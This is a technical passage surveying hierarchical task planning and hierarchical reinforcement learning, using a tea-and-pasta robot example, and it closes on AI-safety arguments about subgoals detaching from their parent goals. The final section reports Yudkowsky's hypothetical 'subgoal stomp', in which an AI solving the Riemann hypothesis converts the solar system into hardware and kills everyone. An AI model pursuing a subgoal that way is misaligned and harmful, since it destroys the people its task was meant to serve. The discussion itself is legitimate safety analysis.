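Tree-shaped hierarchies are still common in new systems. *HTN-Orchestrate* (2026) plans work for teams of language-model agents using a rooted tree. One subtask can depend on another's result only if the two have the same parent. In a kitchen planned this way, a "boil water" subtask under "make tea" could not supply a step under "make pasta". The planner would have to move "boil water" up a level, beside "make tea" and "make pasta", and make both depend on it.

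### Inserting steps, and goals in place of tasks

Writing a complete set of methods is difficult, so some planners also allow task insertion, which means adding actions that don't appear in any method. *Hierarchical Task Network Planning with Task Insertion and State Constraints* (Xiao, Herzig and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a traveller who has to get to the centre of Melbourne. The only method for this task is a flight, which ends at the airport, so the planner applies the method and then inserts a taxi ride.

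Insertion only adds steps, so it doesn't help with the kitchen methods above. It does help if the designer leaves boiling out of both recipes and makes hot water a precondition of brewing and cooking, because the planner can then insert a single boiling step before both. However, the planner then lacks the guidance that a method for boiling would have provided.

Another remedy replaces tasks with goals, which are conditions on the state of the world. *A Hierarchical Goal-Based Formalism and Algorithm for Single-Agent Planning* (Shivashankar, Kuter and colleagues, 2012) introduced hierarchical goal networks, in which methods split goals into subgoals. Its planner, GDP, keeps a list of goals and checks the first one. If that goal already holds, GDP removes it from the list. Otherwise GDP picks an action or a method that helps to achieve it, then either adds the action to the plan or puts the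 method's subgoals at the front of the list.

In the kitchen, the subgoal "there is hot water" is false when GDP starts on the tea, so GDP adds a step to boil water. When the same subgoal comes up for the pasta, GDP removes it if enough hot water is left. If the water has gone cold, the subgoal is false again and GDP correctly adds another boiling step. But this sharing depends on what GDP happens to have done already. If the plan uses the microwave for the tea, there is no hot kettle to reuse for the pasta.

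A task can also be complete when its goal is not met. An HTN planner counts "boil water" as done once its steps are done, even if the water is cold by the time the pasta goes in. Shivashankar and colleagues describe a common mistake of this type, in which a designer translates "achieve both goals" into "achieve the first, then achieve the second" and forgets that achieving the second may undo the first. The HTN planner SHOP was out of the 2000 International Planning Competition after an incorrect translation led it to return a wrong answer.

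Shivashankar and colleagues prove that their goal networks have the same expressive power as HTN planning with fully ordered subtasks. Their translation from goals to tasks gives every goal a method with no subtasks that applies when the goal already holds. The kitchen designer could make the same repair by hand, but the translation makes it automatically for every goal. In *Hierarchical Goal Networks and Goal-Driven Autonomy*, Shivashankar, Alford and colleagues (2013) let the order of the goals stay open and have the planner fall back on ordinary planning where methods are missing.

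### Sharing a task between two parents

The Action Notation Markup Language (ANML), a planning language for problems with complex timing and resources, directly permits task sharing. *Hierarchical Planning* (Alford, Shivashankar and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with two tasks that begin with the same setup step. Under standard HTN rules, every solution contains two setups, whereas ANML also allows a solution with one.

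To compare the rules, they define goal-task networks, which can contain both tasks and goals. Sharing merges two tasks into one. It is allowed only if the tasks have the same name and nothing in the network has to come before either of them. In the kitchen example, the planner can merge the two "boil water" tasks after step 3. The final plan then has six actions instead of eight and a total cost of 7. The planner can't merge them if the robot has to finish the tea first.

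Merging depends only on names and ordering, so it can't distinguish a shared achievement from a shared procedure. Suppose the owner takes two spoonfuls of sugar, and the network contains "add a spoonful of sugar" twice in no fixed order. Merging these tasks gives a formally valid plan with one spoonful. Merging is optional, but a planner that minimizes cost would do it. The designer would have to prevent this by ordering the two tasks or giving them different names.

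Sharing doesn't make the formalism more expressive, since standard HTN planning can describe every set of plans that HTN planning with sharing can. Alford, Shivashankar and colleagues prove this by translating any problem with goals, insertion, sharing, or a combination of these into a standard HTN problem with exactly the same plans.

The translation handles sharing by merging only primitive tasks, which is enough because the planner can decompose both "boil water" tasks in the same way and merge the resulting steps. The translation gives each action a flag that is true only immediately after the robot performs that action. It also replaces each primitive task with a stand-in that has two methods. One performs the action, and the other does nothing but requires the flag to be true. Once the robot has filled the kettle for the tea, the planner can use the do-nothing method for the pasta's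 filling step, and it can do the same after the robot switches the kettle on. A standard planner can therefore produce the plan that boils water once, but only from rewritten methods. Alford, Shivashankar and colleagues don't recommend planning this way, because the rewriting hides the sharing from anyone who checks the methods and from some search techniques.

### Deciding whether a plan exists

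General HTN planning is undecidable, so no program can determine for every problem whether a plan exists. It is semi-decidable, so a program can eventually confirm that a solvable problem has a plan, but it may run forever on an unsolvable one.

The original proof, by Erol, Hendler and Nau, uses two parallel tasks. One produces a sequence of symbols according to one grammar, and the other must consume it according to another. A plan exists only if some sequence fits both grammars, and no program can decide in general whether such a sequence exists. Alford, Shivashankar and colleagues observe that the proof still holds with task sharing. Nothing can be merged, because the steps within each task are in a fixed order and the two tasks have no names in common.

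This result requires both methods that can lead back to the same task and steps whose order is not fixed. No kitchen method leads back to its own task, so the kitchen problem is decidable. *Tight Bounds for HTN Planning* identifies many other decidable classes that a designer can recognize from the form of the methods.

Allowing insertion makes the general problem decidable. If decomposing "clean the house" produces "clean the house" again at any depth, the planner can cut out the loop and insert any of the loop's actions that the plan still needs. It therefore only has to consider decompositions without such loops, of which there are finitely many.

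The table combines results from Alford, Bercher and Aha and from Alford, Shivashankar and colleagues for problems without variables, whose tasks or goals need not be in a fixed order. PSPACE contains the problems that a program can solve with memory that grows at most polynomially with the problem's size. NEXPTIME contains those that it could solve in exponential time if it guessed correctly at every choice. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it.

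| What the network contains | What the planner may do | Deciding whether a plan exists |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Decompose | Undecidable |
| Goals | Decompose | Undecidable |
| Tasks | Decompose and share | Undecidable |
| Tasks | Decompose and insert | NEXPTIME-complete |
| Tasks | Decompose, insert and share | In NEXPTIME, and at least as hard as any problem in PSPACE |
| Goals | Decompose and insert | PSPACE-complete |

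When the planner can both insert and share tasks, it can merge two tasks whenever the rules allow. Merging removes the steps of one task, but the planner can insert any that turn out to be necessary, so merging never rules out a plan. Merging whenever possible keeps the number of tasks the planner has to consider at once small. Alford, Shivashankar and colleagues conjecture that this version may be PSPACE-complete. That would make it easier than planning with insertion alone if the complexity classes of the two problems differ, as most computer scientists believe.

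If tasks have variables, such as "open door X", planning with insertion becomes 2-NEXPTIME-complete, where the time bound is an exponential of an exponential. Xiao and colleagues prove that the problem stays in this class when the designer adds state constraints, which require a condition to hold throughout part of the plan. In one example, a robot must keep at least 10 percent of its battery charge for emergencies. In the kitchen, a constraint could require the water to stay hot from when it boils until the robot cooks the pasta, which would keep a shared result in place until its last use.

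These results all concern whether a plan exists, and the kitchen example has one with or without sharing. Sharing usually affects only the cost, but it can decide whether a plan exists when resources are short, for example if the robot has only enough gas for one boiling.

### Merging finished plans

A designer can also leave the planners unchanged and merge their finished plans, as Yang and colleagues do with the trips to the bakery and the dairy. The merged plan includes a direct drive between the shops that was in neither original plan. Merging tasks by name could not produce this drive, because the two drives it replaces have different names.

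Finding the optimal merged plan is NP-hard even with only one plan per goal. Yang and colleagues show that it becomes easy under two restrictions. First, the actions fall into separate classes, and actions can merge exactly when they belong to the same class. Second, the plans never require some action of class A to come before one of class B and also some action of B to come before one of A. The program can then merge all the actions within each class, in time that grows at most with the cube of the number of actions.

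Machining often satisfies both restrictions. A workshop can drill two holes of the same diameter together to avoid changing the tool, and the types of operation have a natural order. The shopping trip violates the second restriction, because merging one pair of drives prevents merging the other. For cases like this, Yang and colleagues give a faster method that merges step by step. It doesn't guarantee an optimal plan, but it finds one for the bread and milk trip.

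The result is only the best combination of the plans the separate planners supplied. Supplying several plans for each goal allows better combinations, but choosing among them is NP-hard, so Yang and colleagues use a heuristic search.

Goals can also help each other without sharing a step. Nau (1993), in *Enabling-Condition Interactions and Finding Good Plans*, argues that planning research had paid too little attention to cases where achieving one condition makes another easier to achieve. For example, if the robot has to boil fresh water for the pasta, a kettle still warm from the tea will take less energy. The robot still boils water twice, but adding up the energy each boiling would take on its own overestimates the total.

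### Pricing a new plan against existing ones

Agents usually take on goals one at a time, when they already have other plans. In 2001 the philosopher John Horty and the computer scientist Martha Pollack set out a rule for this situation, in which a new option costs only what it adds to the plans the agent has already adopted:

$$\text{cost}(P \text{ given } C) = \text{cost}(C \text{ and } P \text{ together}) - \text{cost}(C)$$

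Here $C$ is the set of adopted plans, $P$ is the new plan, and each cost is the minimum cost of carrying out the plans, counting shared steps once. The difference can be larger than the cost of $P$ alone if $P$ interferes with the adopted plans.

Suppose boiling costs 5 and the other figures are as before. Tea costs 7 and is worth 10, so the robot adopts it. The owner then asks for pasta, which is worth 6. Pasta would cost 7 alone, but it adds only 2 to the tea plan, so the robot correctly adopts it too.

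Now suppose the owner cancels the tea before the robot has filled the kettle. Pasta costs 7 again and is worth 6, so the robot should drop it too. But a robot that has stored the earlier cost of 2 will carry on, spending 5 on boiled water that is worth only 6 − 2 = 4. A shared subgoal can therefore get excess weight even when no benefit is counted twice. The weight is not detached, because the water still serves the pasta. If the owner cancels the tea after the kettle has boiled, the remaining steps cost only 2, so the robot should finish the pasta.

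The rule is right in each of these cases if the robot reapplies it after every change, including changes that make rejected plans worthwhile. If the owner had asked for the pasta first, the robot would have rejected it because its cost would have been 7, and it would need to reconsider the pasta after adopting the tea.

Even then, considering one plan at a time can miss a good combination. With the old kettle, where boiling costs 9, the robot rejects each dish on its own, so neither becomes part of the context for the other. The robot would have to evaluate the two plans as a pair to see that they are worth carrying out together.

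*A Combinatorial Auction for Collaborative Planning* (Hunsberger and Grosz, 2000) extends the problem to groups in which no agent knows everyone's existing commitments. Agents bid for roles in a joint activity and can attach time constraints to protect what they have already agreed to do. A robot that is already boiling water for tea could bid 2 to make pasta when another robot would need 7. But the low bid would depend on the tea, so if the tea were cancelled, making the pasta could cost the robot more than it bid.

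### What HTN methods leave out

An HTN method specifies which subtasks can serve a parent task, but not how much the parent is worth. *Hierarchical Task Network planning in the Goal Lifecycle* defines a method as a head, the task it is for, its preconditions and its subtasks. None of these is a number that could be passed down to "boil water" and counted twice. The standard planner doesn't assign a value to a shared subgoal, and its mistake is to do too much work for it.

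*A Probabilistic Framework for Hierarchical Goal Recognition* (2026) notes that standard HTN planners return a minimum-cost plan. It aims to infer an agent's goals from its behaviour, which requires the most probable plan instead, and it proposes that future HTN planners optimize probability directly. The robot can't use either objective to decide whether a dish is worth making. A planner that minimizes cost takes the initial tasks as given, so it will plan the pasta even if the pasta costs more than it is worth.

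Xiao and colleagues cite 2009 work by Sohrabi, Baier and McIlraith that added user preferences to HTN planning. An owner could use preferences to rank a plan with fresh water above one with reheated water, for example.

Oversubscription planning, which doesn't need a task hierarchy, assigns value directly to outcomes. As *Finding Optimal Cost-Bounded Plan Reductions* (2026) defines it, each fact about the world has a utility, and the plan has to stay within a cost limit. The designer of the original kitchen could assign 10 to served tea, 6 to served pasta and 0 to hot water. With a limit of 7 the robot can make both dishes, and with a limit of 5 it should make only the tea. Because hot water has no utility, the planner produces it only when a dish needs it.

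The same paper describes a way to shorten a finished plan. A planner goes through the actions in order and either applies or skips each one, and skipping adds nothing to the plan's cost. In the HTN plan that boils water twice, this would remove the second boiling if the water were still hot. The shorter plan would work in the kitchen, but it would not solve the original HTN problem, because one "boil water" task would remain undone.

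HTN planning also needs a record of what each step is for. Xiao and colleagues note that a compound task disappears from the network when the planner decomposes it, while the decomposition tree keeps every intermediate task. If the robot has only the final list of actions and the owner cancels both dishes, it may still fill the kettle and boil the water, because the list doesn't record that these steps were for the dishes.

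*Lose the Order, Keep the Hierarchy* (2026) improves finished HTN plans by removing unnecessary ordering constraints while keeping the decomposition tree. The robot can use the tree to trace each step back to a dish, so it knows which steps to cancel when the owner cancels that dish. If the tea and the pasta share one boiling step, the record of that step needs two parents, so that the robot keeps the step when the owner cancels only the tea and deletes it when the owner cancels the pasta too.

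## Formal analysis: the value of a shared subroutine in hierarchical reinforcement learning

Unlike a standard HTN planner, a hierarchical reinforcement learner estimates a value for every routine it can run, and several parent routines may call the same one. If each parent added to that value, it would grow with the number of parents. Dietterich's MAXQ method avoids this by keeping the reward earned during a routine separate from the reward its parent gets afterwards.

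### The taxi task

Dietterich explains MAXQ with a simulated taxi on a grid of 25 squares. A passenger waits at one of four marked locations and wants to go to one of the four. The taxi can move one square in any of four directions, pick the passenger up, or put the passenger down. Every action gives a reward of −1, and delivering the passenger gives a reward of 20.

The designer supplies the task graph, which lists what each task may call:

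- Root, the whole job, can call Get and Put.
- Get can call Navigate and the pickup action.
- Put can call Navigate and the putdown action.
- Navigate, which takes a target location as a parameter, can call the four moves.

The designer also specifies when each task ends, and the learner has to find a policy for each task. Calls work as they do in an ordinary program. Root calls Get, Get calls Navigate, and control returns to Get when the taxi arrives. Navigate has two parents, but only one calls it at a time.

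### Separate values for the child and its parents

MAXQ splits the value of calling a child task into two parts:

$$Q(i,s,a) = V(a,s) + C(i,s,a)$$

Here $i$ is the parent task, $s$ is the current state, and $a$ is the child, which can be a task or a single action. $V(a,s)$ is the reward the learner expects while the child runs. $C(i,s,a)$ is the completion value, the reward the learner expects from the time the child ends until the parent ends. For a single action, $V$ is the expected immediate reward. For a larger task, $V$ is the $Q$ of whichever child its policy calls next, so the learner can apply the equation again at each lower level.

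Suppose that the taxi is three moves from the passenger, who wants to go to a location four moves further on. The taxi makes three moves, picks the passenger up, makes four more moves and puts the passenger down. The nine actions cost 9 and the delivery earns 20, for a total of 11. Navigate runs twice:

| | Called by Get | Called by Put |
|---|---|---|
| Value of Navigate itself | −3 | −4 |
| Completion value for the parent | −1 | 19 |
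| Value of the call to the parent | −4 | 15 |

After the first drive, Get receives a reward of −1 for the pickup. After the second, Put receives −1 for the putdown and the reward of 20. The two calls are worth −4 and 15, which add up to 11.

The fare appears only in the completion value for Put. Navigate's value includes only the reward for driving, which is −1 per square, so a drive of four squares is worth −4 whether or not there is a passenger in the taxi. The learner computes this value from one set of tables for Navigate, and it keeps a separate table of completion values for each link from a parent task to Navigate. In Dietterich's most compact version of the task, Navigate's tables hold 400 numbers, and the table for each of the two links holds four.

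A third parent task wouldn't change this. Dietterich also considers a taxi that can run out of fuel, which adds a task, Refuel, that calls Navigate to reach a filling station. The learner then needs completion values for Refuel's calls to Navigate and entries for the new target, but the drive of four squares is still worth −4.

The learner finds the value of a whole state by adding completion values along the currently active chain of calls. Just before the taxi's first move, the move itself is worth −1, the rest of Navigate −2, the rest of Get −1, and the rest of Root 15, for a total of 11 again. MAXQ follows only one path, whereas a path sum over a goal graph adds up every path that leads to a subgoal. Dietterich proves that MAXQ can represent the exact expected reward of any policy that fits the task graph.

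But these figures don't measure how important Navigate is. If the taxi could turn down jobs without penalty, losing the ability to navigate would reduce the root's value by the full 11, yet Navigate's own values are −3 and −4. To find its marginal value, we still have to compare the root's value with and without it.

### Recursive and hierarchical optimality

MAXQ's learning algorithm converges to what Dietterich calls a recursively optimal policy. Each task's policy is the best for that task given its children's policies, without regard to what happens after the task ends. A hierarchically optimal policy earns the most reward overall among all the policies the task graph allows. The two can differ when a task can end in more than one way.

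In one of Dietterich's examples, a robot has to leave a room by one of two doors and then reach a goal in the next room. The goal is two moves from the upper door and six from the lower one. If the robot starts two moves from the lower door and four from the upper one, the recursively optimal routine for leaving the room takes the lower door, for a total of eight moves, although the trip through the upper door would have taken six.

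The same thing can happen to a shared achievement. With the original kitchen figures, the robot can boil one kettle for both dishes at a cost of 3, or spend 2 on the microwave for the tea and 2 on a pan for the pasta. Suppose that Root calls a tea routine first and then a pasta routine:

| How the tea routine heats water | Value of the tea routine | Value of the pasta routine afterwards | Total |
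|---|---|---|---|
| Kettle | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Microwave | 6 | 2 | 8 |

A recursively optimal tea routine chooses the microwave, because the kettle's benefit to the pasta comes after the tea routine ends. The learner therefore gives the shared subgoal too little weight, whereas a path sum that counts the same dinner twice gives it too much.

Dietterich accepts the risk of a worse policy because recursive optimality makes routines easy to reuse. If the best door depends on where the goal is, a hierarchically optimal routine for leaving the room must also depend on the goal's location, and the robot has to learn values for every possible location. A recursively optimal routine needs only the robot's position, so the robot can learn it once and use it for every goal.

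### Exit values

The missing quantity is the exit value, the reward an agent expects after the current routine ends. In 2002 Andre and Russell added it to the two parts that MAXQ uses:

$$Q(s,u) = Q_r(s,u) + Q_c(s,u) + Q_e(s,u)$$

Here $u$ is a choice the agent makes inside a routine. $Q_r$ is the expected reward while the agent carries out that choice, $Q_c$ is the expected reward from then until the routine ends, and $Q_e$ is the exit value. When the taxi is about to make its first move, the three values are −1, −2 and 14. The 14 is the sum of −1 for the pickup and 15 for the whole of Put.

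Maximizing the sum of all three parts gives a hierarchically optimal policy, but the exit value is difficult to learn. It covers all later rewards, so it can depend on almost anything in the world. Marthi, Russell and Andre (2006), in *A Compact, Hierarchically Optimal Q-function Decomposition*, propose calculating it from values the parent already has. The program works as follows:

1. When a parent calls a child, the program looks up how much each state in which the child might end is worth to the parent.
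2. For each choice open to the child, it averages these values, weighted by the learned probability of ending in each state.
3. It adds the result to the child's own $Q_r$ and $Q_c$, and the child takes the choice with the highest total.
4. If the child calls a routine of its own, the program repeats the process with the child's new totals as the parent values.

In the kitchen example, Root would pass the tea routine an exit value of 4 for ending with hot water in the kettle and 2 for ending without it. The kettle then scores 5 + 4 = 9 and the microwave 6 + 2 = 8, so the robot uses the kettle. If the owner cancels the pasta before the robot starts, Root passes 0 for both endings and the robot uses the microwave. The program recalculates the exit values at each call, so the extra weight on hot water disappears along with the parent goal that justified it.

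An agent can ignore exit values when a subroutine can end in only one way. Navigate, for example, always ends with the taxi at its target and everything else unchanged, so every move has the same exit value of 14. Adding the same number to every choice doesn't change which is best, so a recursively optimal Navigate is also optimal for the whole program, however many parents it has.

This argument assumes no discounting. With a discount factor of 0.9, a completion value of 19 is worth about 15.4 if the taxi arrives in two steps and 12.5 if it arrives in four. The taxi should therefore give up more reward along the way for a faster route when the completion value is higher, even though it arrives at the same place.

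Fuel can also break the condition, because different routes may leave different amounts in the tank. Dietterich suggests that the designer assign the penalty for running out of fuel to Root and leave fuel out of Navigate. In his version of the task every move burns one unit, so the shortest route also uses the least fuel and Navigate can choose well without tracking it. Navigate could choose badly if the shortest route went over a hill and used more fuel than a longer one.

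Marthi and colleagues show that even a routine with several possible exit states needs exit values only for the variables that it affects and that also matter to its parent. In one of their examples, a toll depends on traffic, and traffic changes each time the taxi serves a passenger. The change doesn't depend on which passenger the taxi picks, so the program can leave future tolls out of that decision.

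If traffic instead changes at every time step, the choice of passenger affects it, but only because a longer trip gives traffic more time to change. The parent can therefore average over the possible traffic levels and pass exit values that depend only on the time and on the variables the trip changes directly, such as the taxi's position. This simplification is no longer exact if the routine should change its route when traffic changes on the way.

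### Callers that need different exits

Suppose that a routine can end in state x or state y at the same cost, and that two parents call it. Parent 1 makes 90 percent of the calls, and x is worth 1 more to it than y. Parent 2 makes the other 10 percent, and y is worth 5 more to it than x. The routine has no information about which parent called it. If each parent's worse exit counts as 0, the average exit values per call are

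$$x:\; 0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0 = 0.9 \qquad\qquad y:\; 0.9 \times 0 + 0.1 \times 5 = 0.5$$

The routine learns to end in x. This is the best fixed choice for both parents together, but parent 2 loses 5 every time it calls the routine. The routine would learn to end in y only if parent 2 made more than one in six of the calls.

The calculation follows a method that Dietterich suggests for improving MAXQ. Each time a routine ends, the learner moves its stored value for the end state towards the parent's value for that state. If the routine's description of the state leaves out something important, the stored value becomes an average over the cases the description doesn't distinguish, weighted by how often they occur. Here the description leaves out which parent called the routine.

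Frequency also matters in newer methods such as *option-critic*, which trains options directly on the environment's reward. *Discovering Temporal Structure* describes a training update that weights each combination of state and option by how often it occurs, with later occurrences counting for less. An option that serves two callers and can't distinguish them will therefore adapt mostly to the more frequent one, unless the option's behavior affects reward much more when the other calls it.

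Extra callers thus affect which version of the routine the agent learns, but they don't inflate the routine's value. The agent can still keep using that version after the goals that produced it are gone. Suppose the designer removes parent 1. Exit x is now worth 0 on every call and y is worth 5, but the stored values are still 0.9 and 0.5, so the routine continues to end in x. If each run moves the stored value for x a tenth of the way towards 0, it falls below 0.5 after six runs, and the seventh run ends in y. If learning has stopped, the routine will end in x indefinitely.

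Giving the routine information about its caller solves the problem, because it can then end in x for parent 1 and in y for parent 2. The average gain per call rises from 0.9 to 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4. However, learning is slower. If the learner keeps separate tables for each caller and needs 100 runs to fill a set, parent 2's tables will take about 1,000 calls in total to fill, because only a tenth of the calls come from parent 2.

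Two other solutions are less demanding. The program can pass exit values to the routine, as Marthi and colleagues propose, and the routine can still share what it learns about how to reach each exit. Or the designer can write two versions of the routine, one for each exit, and let each parent learn which to call. Dietterich recommends this when there are only a few plausible sets of exit values.

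Sharing also makes the parents' own values less stable. A completion value depends on where the child routine ends, so if parent 1's calls retrain that routine to end in x, parent 2's completion value becomes out of date even though parent 2's task hasn't changed. *Discovering Temporal Structure* calls this kind of instability a fundamental challenge for hierarchical agents. Dietterich's convergence proof handles it by working up from the lowest tasks, whose values settle before those of their parents.

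### Options that take different lengths of time

The learner also needs a value for an option that may take two steps or two hundred. It can wait until the option ends after $\tau$ steps and then update its estimate:

$$Q(s,o) \leftarrow Q(s,o) + \alpha\left[\, r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \dots + \gamma^{\tau-1} r_\tau + \gamma^{\tau} \max_{o'} Q(s',o') - Q(s,o) \right]$$

Here $s$ is the state where option $o$ started, $s'$ is the state where it ended, and $\alpha$ sets how far each run moves the estimate. The sum covers rewards received while the option runs, and the term with $\gamma^{\tau}$ covers everything afterwards.

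Suppose the taxi is driving to a destination where putting the passenger down is worth 19, and the discount factor is 0.9. If the drive takes four moves, starting it is worth −3.44 + 12.47 = 9.03. If it takes six, starting it is worth 5.41. When both durations are equally likely, the estimate approaches the average, 7.22. Using the average duration of five moves would give 7.12, which is slightly too low because discounting isn't linear in time.

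Each estimate is for one starting state and already includes everything that follows. An option that is useful in many situations has many entries in the table, and the learner doesn't add them together.

Learning only at the end of an option wastes experience. If the option's behaviour depends only on the current state, the learner can also treat each state along the way as a starting point, so one drive of six moves can provide six updates.

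An agent that always runs an option to its end may keep going after the reason for running it is gone. Dietterich built a version of the taxi task in which the passenger sometimes chooses a new destination just after the trip begins. A taxi committed to Navigate drives to the old destination before it can respond. In the kitchen, a robot with the same rule would finish boiling the kettle even if the owner had cancelled both dishes.

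The agent can instead check its options while they run. *Discovering Temporal Structure* describes a rule from the 1999 options paper by Sutton, Precup and Singh, under which the agent interrupts an option whenever continuing it is worth less than the value of the current state. That value accounts for the chance to choose another option. If the options don't change, interrupting them this way never gives a lower value than running each one to its end. In the kitchen, the rule stops the kettle only if the robot's values take the cancelled orders into account. Otherwise the robot still expects someone to want the water.

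If an agent can interrupt its options without restriction while it is still learning them, it may learn to stop every option after a single step, which removes the hierarchy.

To plan several options in a row, an agent must also predict the state in which each one ends. *Discovering Temporal Structure* distinguishes models that keep the full range of possible end states, models that keep only the average, and models that group similar states together. Averages are easy to learn but can mislead a planner. Suppose the kettle routine has an even chance of leaving the water at 100 degrees, where it is worth 12, or at 20 degrees, where it is worth nothing. The end state is worth 6 on average, but a planner that uses the average temperature would plan for water at 60 degrees, which is no use for either dish.

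Researchers have recently tried to keep the full range without making planning impractical. The survey describes 2026 work by Farebrother and colleagues on models that predict where an agent will be after following several policies in turn, each for a random length of time. The team trains the models' long-range predictions to agree with shorter-range ones, which reduces the errors that build up over long periods.

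### Pseudo-rewards

A subtask often needs its own target. The designer can supply one with a pseudo-reward, an artificial reward for ending the subtask in a particular state. The robot in Dietterich's two-door example would learn the best route for the whole trip if the pseudo-rewards were −2 for the upper door and −6 for the lower one. But the designer has to know the value of each exit to choose these numbers.

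In 1995, Thomas Dean and Shieu-Hong Lin proposed a way to find exit values automatically. Their method starts with guesses, solves all the subtasks, replaces the guesses with the resulting values, and repeats. This can take as long as solving the original problem without a hierarchy. In most of his experiments, Dietterich used a simpler scheme that gave 0 to every end state that met the subtask's goal and a large penalty, such as −100, to all others.

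Pseudo-rewards can distort the parents' decisions if the learner treats them as real rewards. Suppose the designer gives the kettle routine a pseudo-reward of 5 for boiling the water, which has a real reward of −3. If the value that the parents use includes the 5, boiling appears to be worth 2 in itself. The robot would then boil water even in an empty house, where doing so serves no further goal.

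MAXQ prevents this by learning two completion values for each link. One includes the pseudo-reward, and a subtask uses it only to choose its own actions. The other contains only real reward, and parents use it to decide whether to call the subtask. In the kitchen, boiling would have a value of −3 for the parents, so the robot would boil water only when the rest of a dish was worth more than 3.

The pseudo-reward still affects what the subtask does once it starts. With a penalty of 100 for giving up, a kettle routine would put almost any amount of effort into a faulty kettle. The parent tasks would learn how much effort the routine really takes and might stop calling it, but they couldn't limit a run that had already begun unless they could interrupt it.

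### Reward-respecting subtasks

Many methods for inventing options ignore the original reward. For example, they may reward the agent only for reaching a doorway quickly. *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton, Machado and colleagues, 2022) proposes keeping the original reward throughout the subtask and adding a value for the state in which the subtask stops.

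That stopping value is the agent's current estimate of the state's value in the main task, plus a bonus for a chosen feature, such as being in the doorway. Without the bonus, the subtask would be nearly the same as the main task, and solving it would probably add nothing new.

Their method estimates a state's value by giving each feature a weight and adding up the weights of the features that are present. The bonus replaces the current weight $w_i$ of the chosen feature with one of the highest weights it has had, $\overline{w}_i$:

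$$z_i(s) = \hat{v}(s) + (\overline{w}_i - w_i)\,x_i(s)$$

Here $z_i(s)$ is the stopping value, $\hat{v}(s)$ is the current estimate for the main task, and $x_i(s)$ measures how strongly the feature is present. The agent learns the option for when the feature is valuable.

In the kitchen, hot water is worth 12 when the owner wants both dishes, 4 when the owner wants only pasta, and 0 when the owner wants neither. The robot would learn its kettle option with a stopping value based on 12, but when it later plans, it uses the option's real penalty of 3 and the water's current value. When the owner wants neither dish, boiling is worth 0 − 3 = −3, so the robot leaves the kettle off. As in MAXQ, the artificial value affects how the agent carries out the subtask but not whether it starts it.

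The option can still be too persistent. If the kettle sometimes jams and clearing it carries a penalty of 7, an option that the robot learned with a value of 12 will clear the jam. On a day when the owner wants only pasta, the robot would then take a penalty of 7 to get water worth 4, unless it could interrupt the option.

Sutton and colleagues show how the size of the bonus matters in a grid of two rooms connected by a hallway. Reaching the goal in the second room gives a reward of 1, but the direct route to the hallway crosses an area where every step gives a reward of −1. With a bonus weight of 1 for the hallway, the learned option goes around this area. With a weight of 100, it takes the shortest path through the area, and with a weight of 10 its behaviour is in between. The agent found a good plan much faster when it planned with the option that goes around the penalties than with the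 shortest-path option.

Researchers haven't settled how much a subtask should depend on its own reward and how much on the environment's. *Discovering Temporal Structure* notes that some hierarchical methods train lower levels only on subgoal rewards, some mix in the environment's reward, and option-critic uses no subgoal reward at all. It concludes that no one has yet published a thorough study of the trade-offs.

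### Combining several goals in one option

The methods so far let several parents call one routine in turn. The *option keyboard*, which the survey also describes, can pursue several goals at once. Each basic option has its own reward signal, and a higher level gives each signal a weight. The agent evaluates every basic policy on the weighted sum of the signals and, at each step, takes the action with the highest value under any of those policies. If the values are accurate, the resulting policy is at least as good as the best single basic policy.

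Suppose that the robot has one policy that boils water once to make both tea and pasta, and another that makes only pasta. One signal gives 10 for tea, one gives 6 for pasta, and one subtracts the effort required. With all the weights at 1, making both is worth 10 + 6 − 7 = 9 and making only pasta is worth 6 − 5 = 1. If the owner cancels the tea, its weight drops to 0. The first policy is then worth −1, so the robot switches to the second without learning anything new.

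The weighted sum can be no more accurate than the signals. If the designer gave each dish a signal equal to the full value of a dinner that needs both, the agent would correctly calculate its values from an incorrect reward.

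## Philosophical argument: whether a subgoal can come loose from its parents

In the program of Marthi and colleagues, the extra weight on hot water disappears when the owner cancels the pasta, because the program recalculates exit values at every call. A designer doesn't have to build an agent that way. Writers on AI safety have asked whether a subgoal by its nature loses its weight when its parent goals are cancelled, or whether it can keep some and become a goal in its own right.

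### Desirability that depends on a prediction

Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, describes a "causal goal system", in which child goals get their desirability from the parent goals they are predicted to lead to. He calls a root goal a "supergoal". If tea is desirable and a robot predicts that boiling water will lead to tea, then boiled water becomes desirable too. It stays desirable only while the tea does and the prediction holds.

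In one of his examples, an event is worth 23.75 if it happens and 8.94 if it doesn't, so its total desirability is the difference, 14.81. A second event with an 83 percent chance of bringing about the first has a total desirability of 83 percent of that, or 12.29. When a goal further up loses some of its value, the first event is worth only 19 if it happens, so its total desirability falls to 10.06 and the second event's falls to 8.35. Like marginal value, total desirability compares a world in which the event happens with one in which it doesn't.

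Yudkowsky regards subgoals as a way to save computation. An agent with unlimited computing power could do without them and judge each action directly by its effect on the root goals. Put as a formula, his rule for the desirability of an action is

$$D(a) = \sum_{w} P(w \mid a) \sum_{g} d_g\, f_g(w)$$

Here $a$ is the action, $w$ runs over the possible outcomes, $d_g$ is the desirability of root goal $g$, and $f_g(w)$ is how fully outcome $w$ achieves that goal. The formula has no term for subgoals, so the number of parents a subgoal has doesn't affect the result.

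A system is "cleanly causal" if it contains only decisions, root goals and beliefs. In such a system, the robot's desire for boiled water is just its belief that boiled water leads to tea and pasta. When the owner cancels the tea and the pasta, that belief no longer gives the robot a reason to boil water, and no separate desire remains. A subgoal therefore can't come loose from its parents in a cleanly causal system. This follows from the definition, so it doesn't show whether any particular agent is cleanly causal.

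A path sum can also give a subgoal the wrong desirability when there is only one path and so nothing to count twice. Suppose that turning on the central heating produces hot water, and that hot water leads to tea 90 percent of the time. If tea is worth 8, multiplying along the links gives the heating a value of 7.2. But the water in the radiators is never used to make tea. "Hot water" covers many cases, and what holds for most of them may not hold for the ones the heating produces. Yudkowsky therefore says that desirability is usually, but not always, transitive.

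### Subgoal stomp

Yudkowsky uses the term "subgoal stomp" for when a subgoal replaces a supergoal. In his main example, someone asks an AI to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that was still open in 2001. The AI converts all the matter in the solar system into computing hardware for the job, killing everyone in the process.

He gives two main ways this could happen. One is that the AI doesn't look far enough ahead. It checks whether the hardware would help with the proof, but not whether building it would harm the people who asked for the proof. In this case the AI still fully values its root goals but misjudges how the subgoal affects them.

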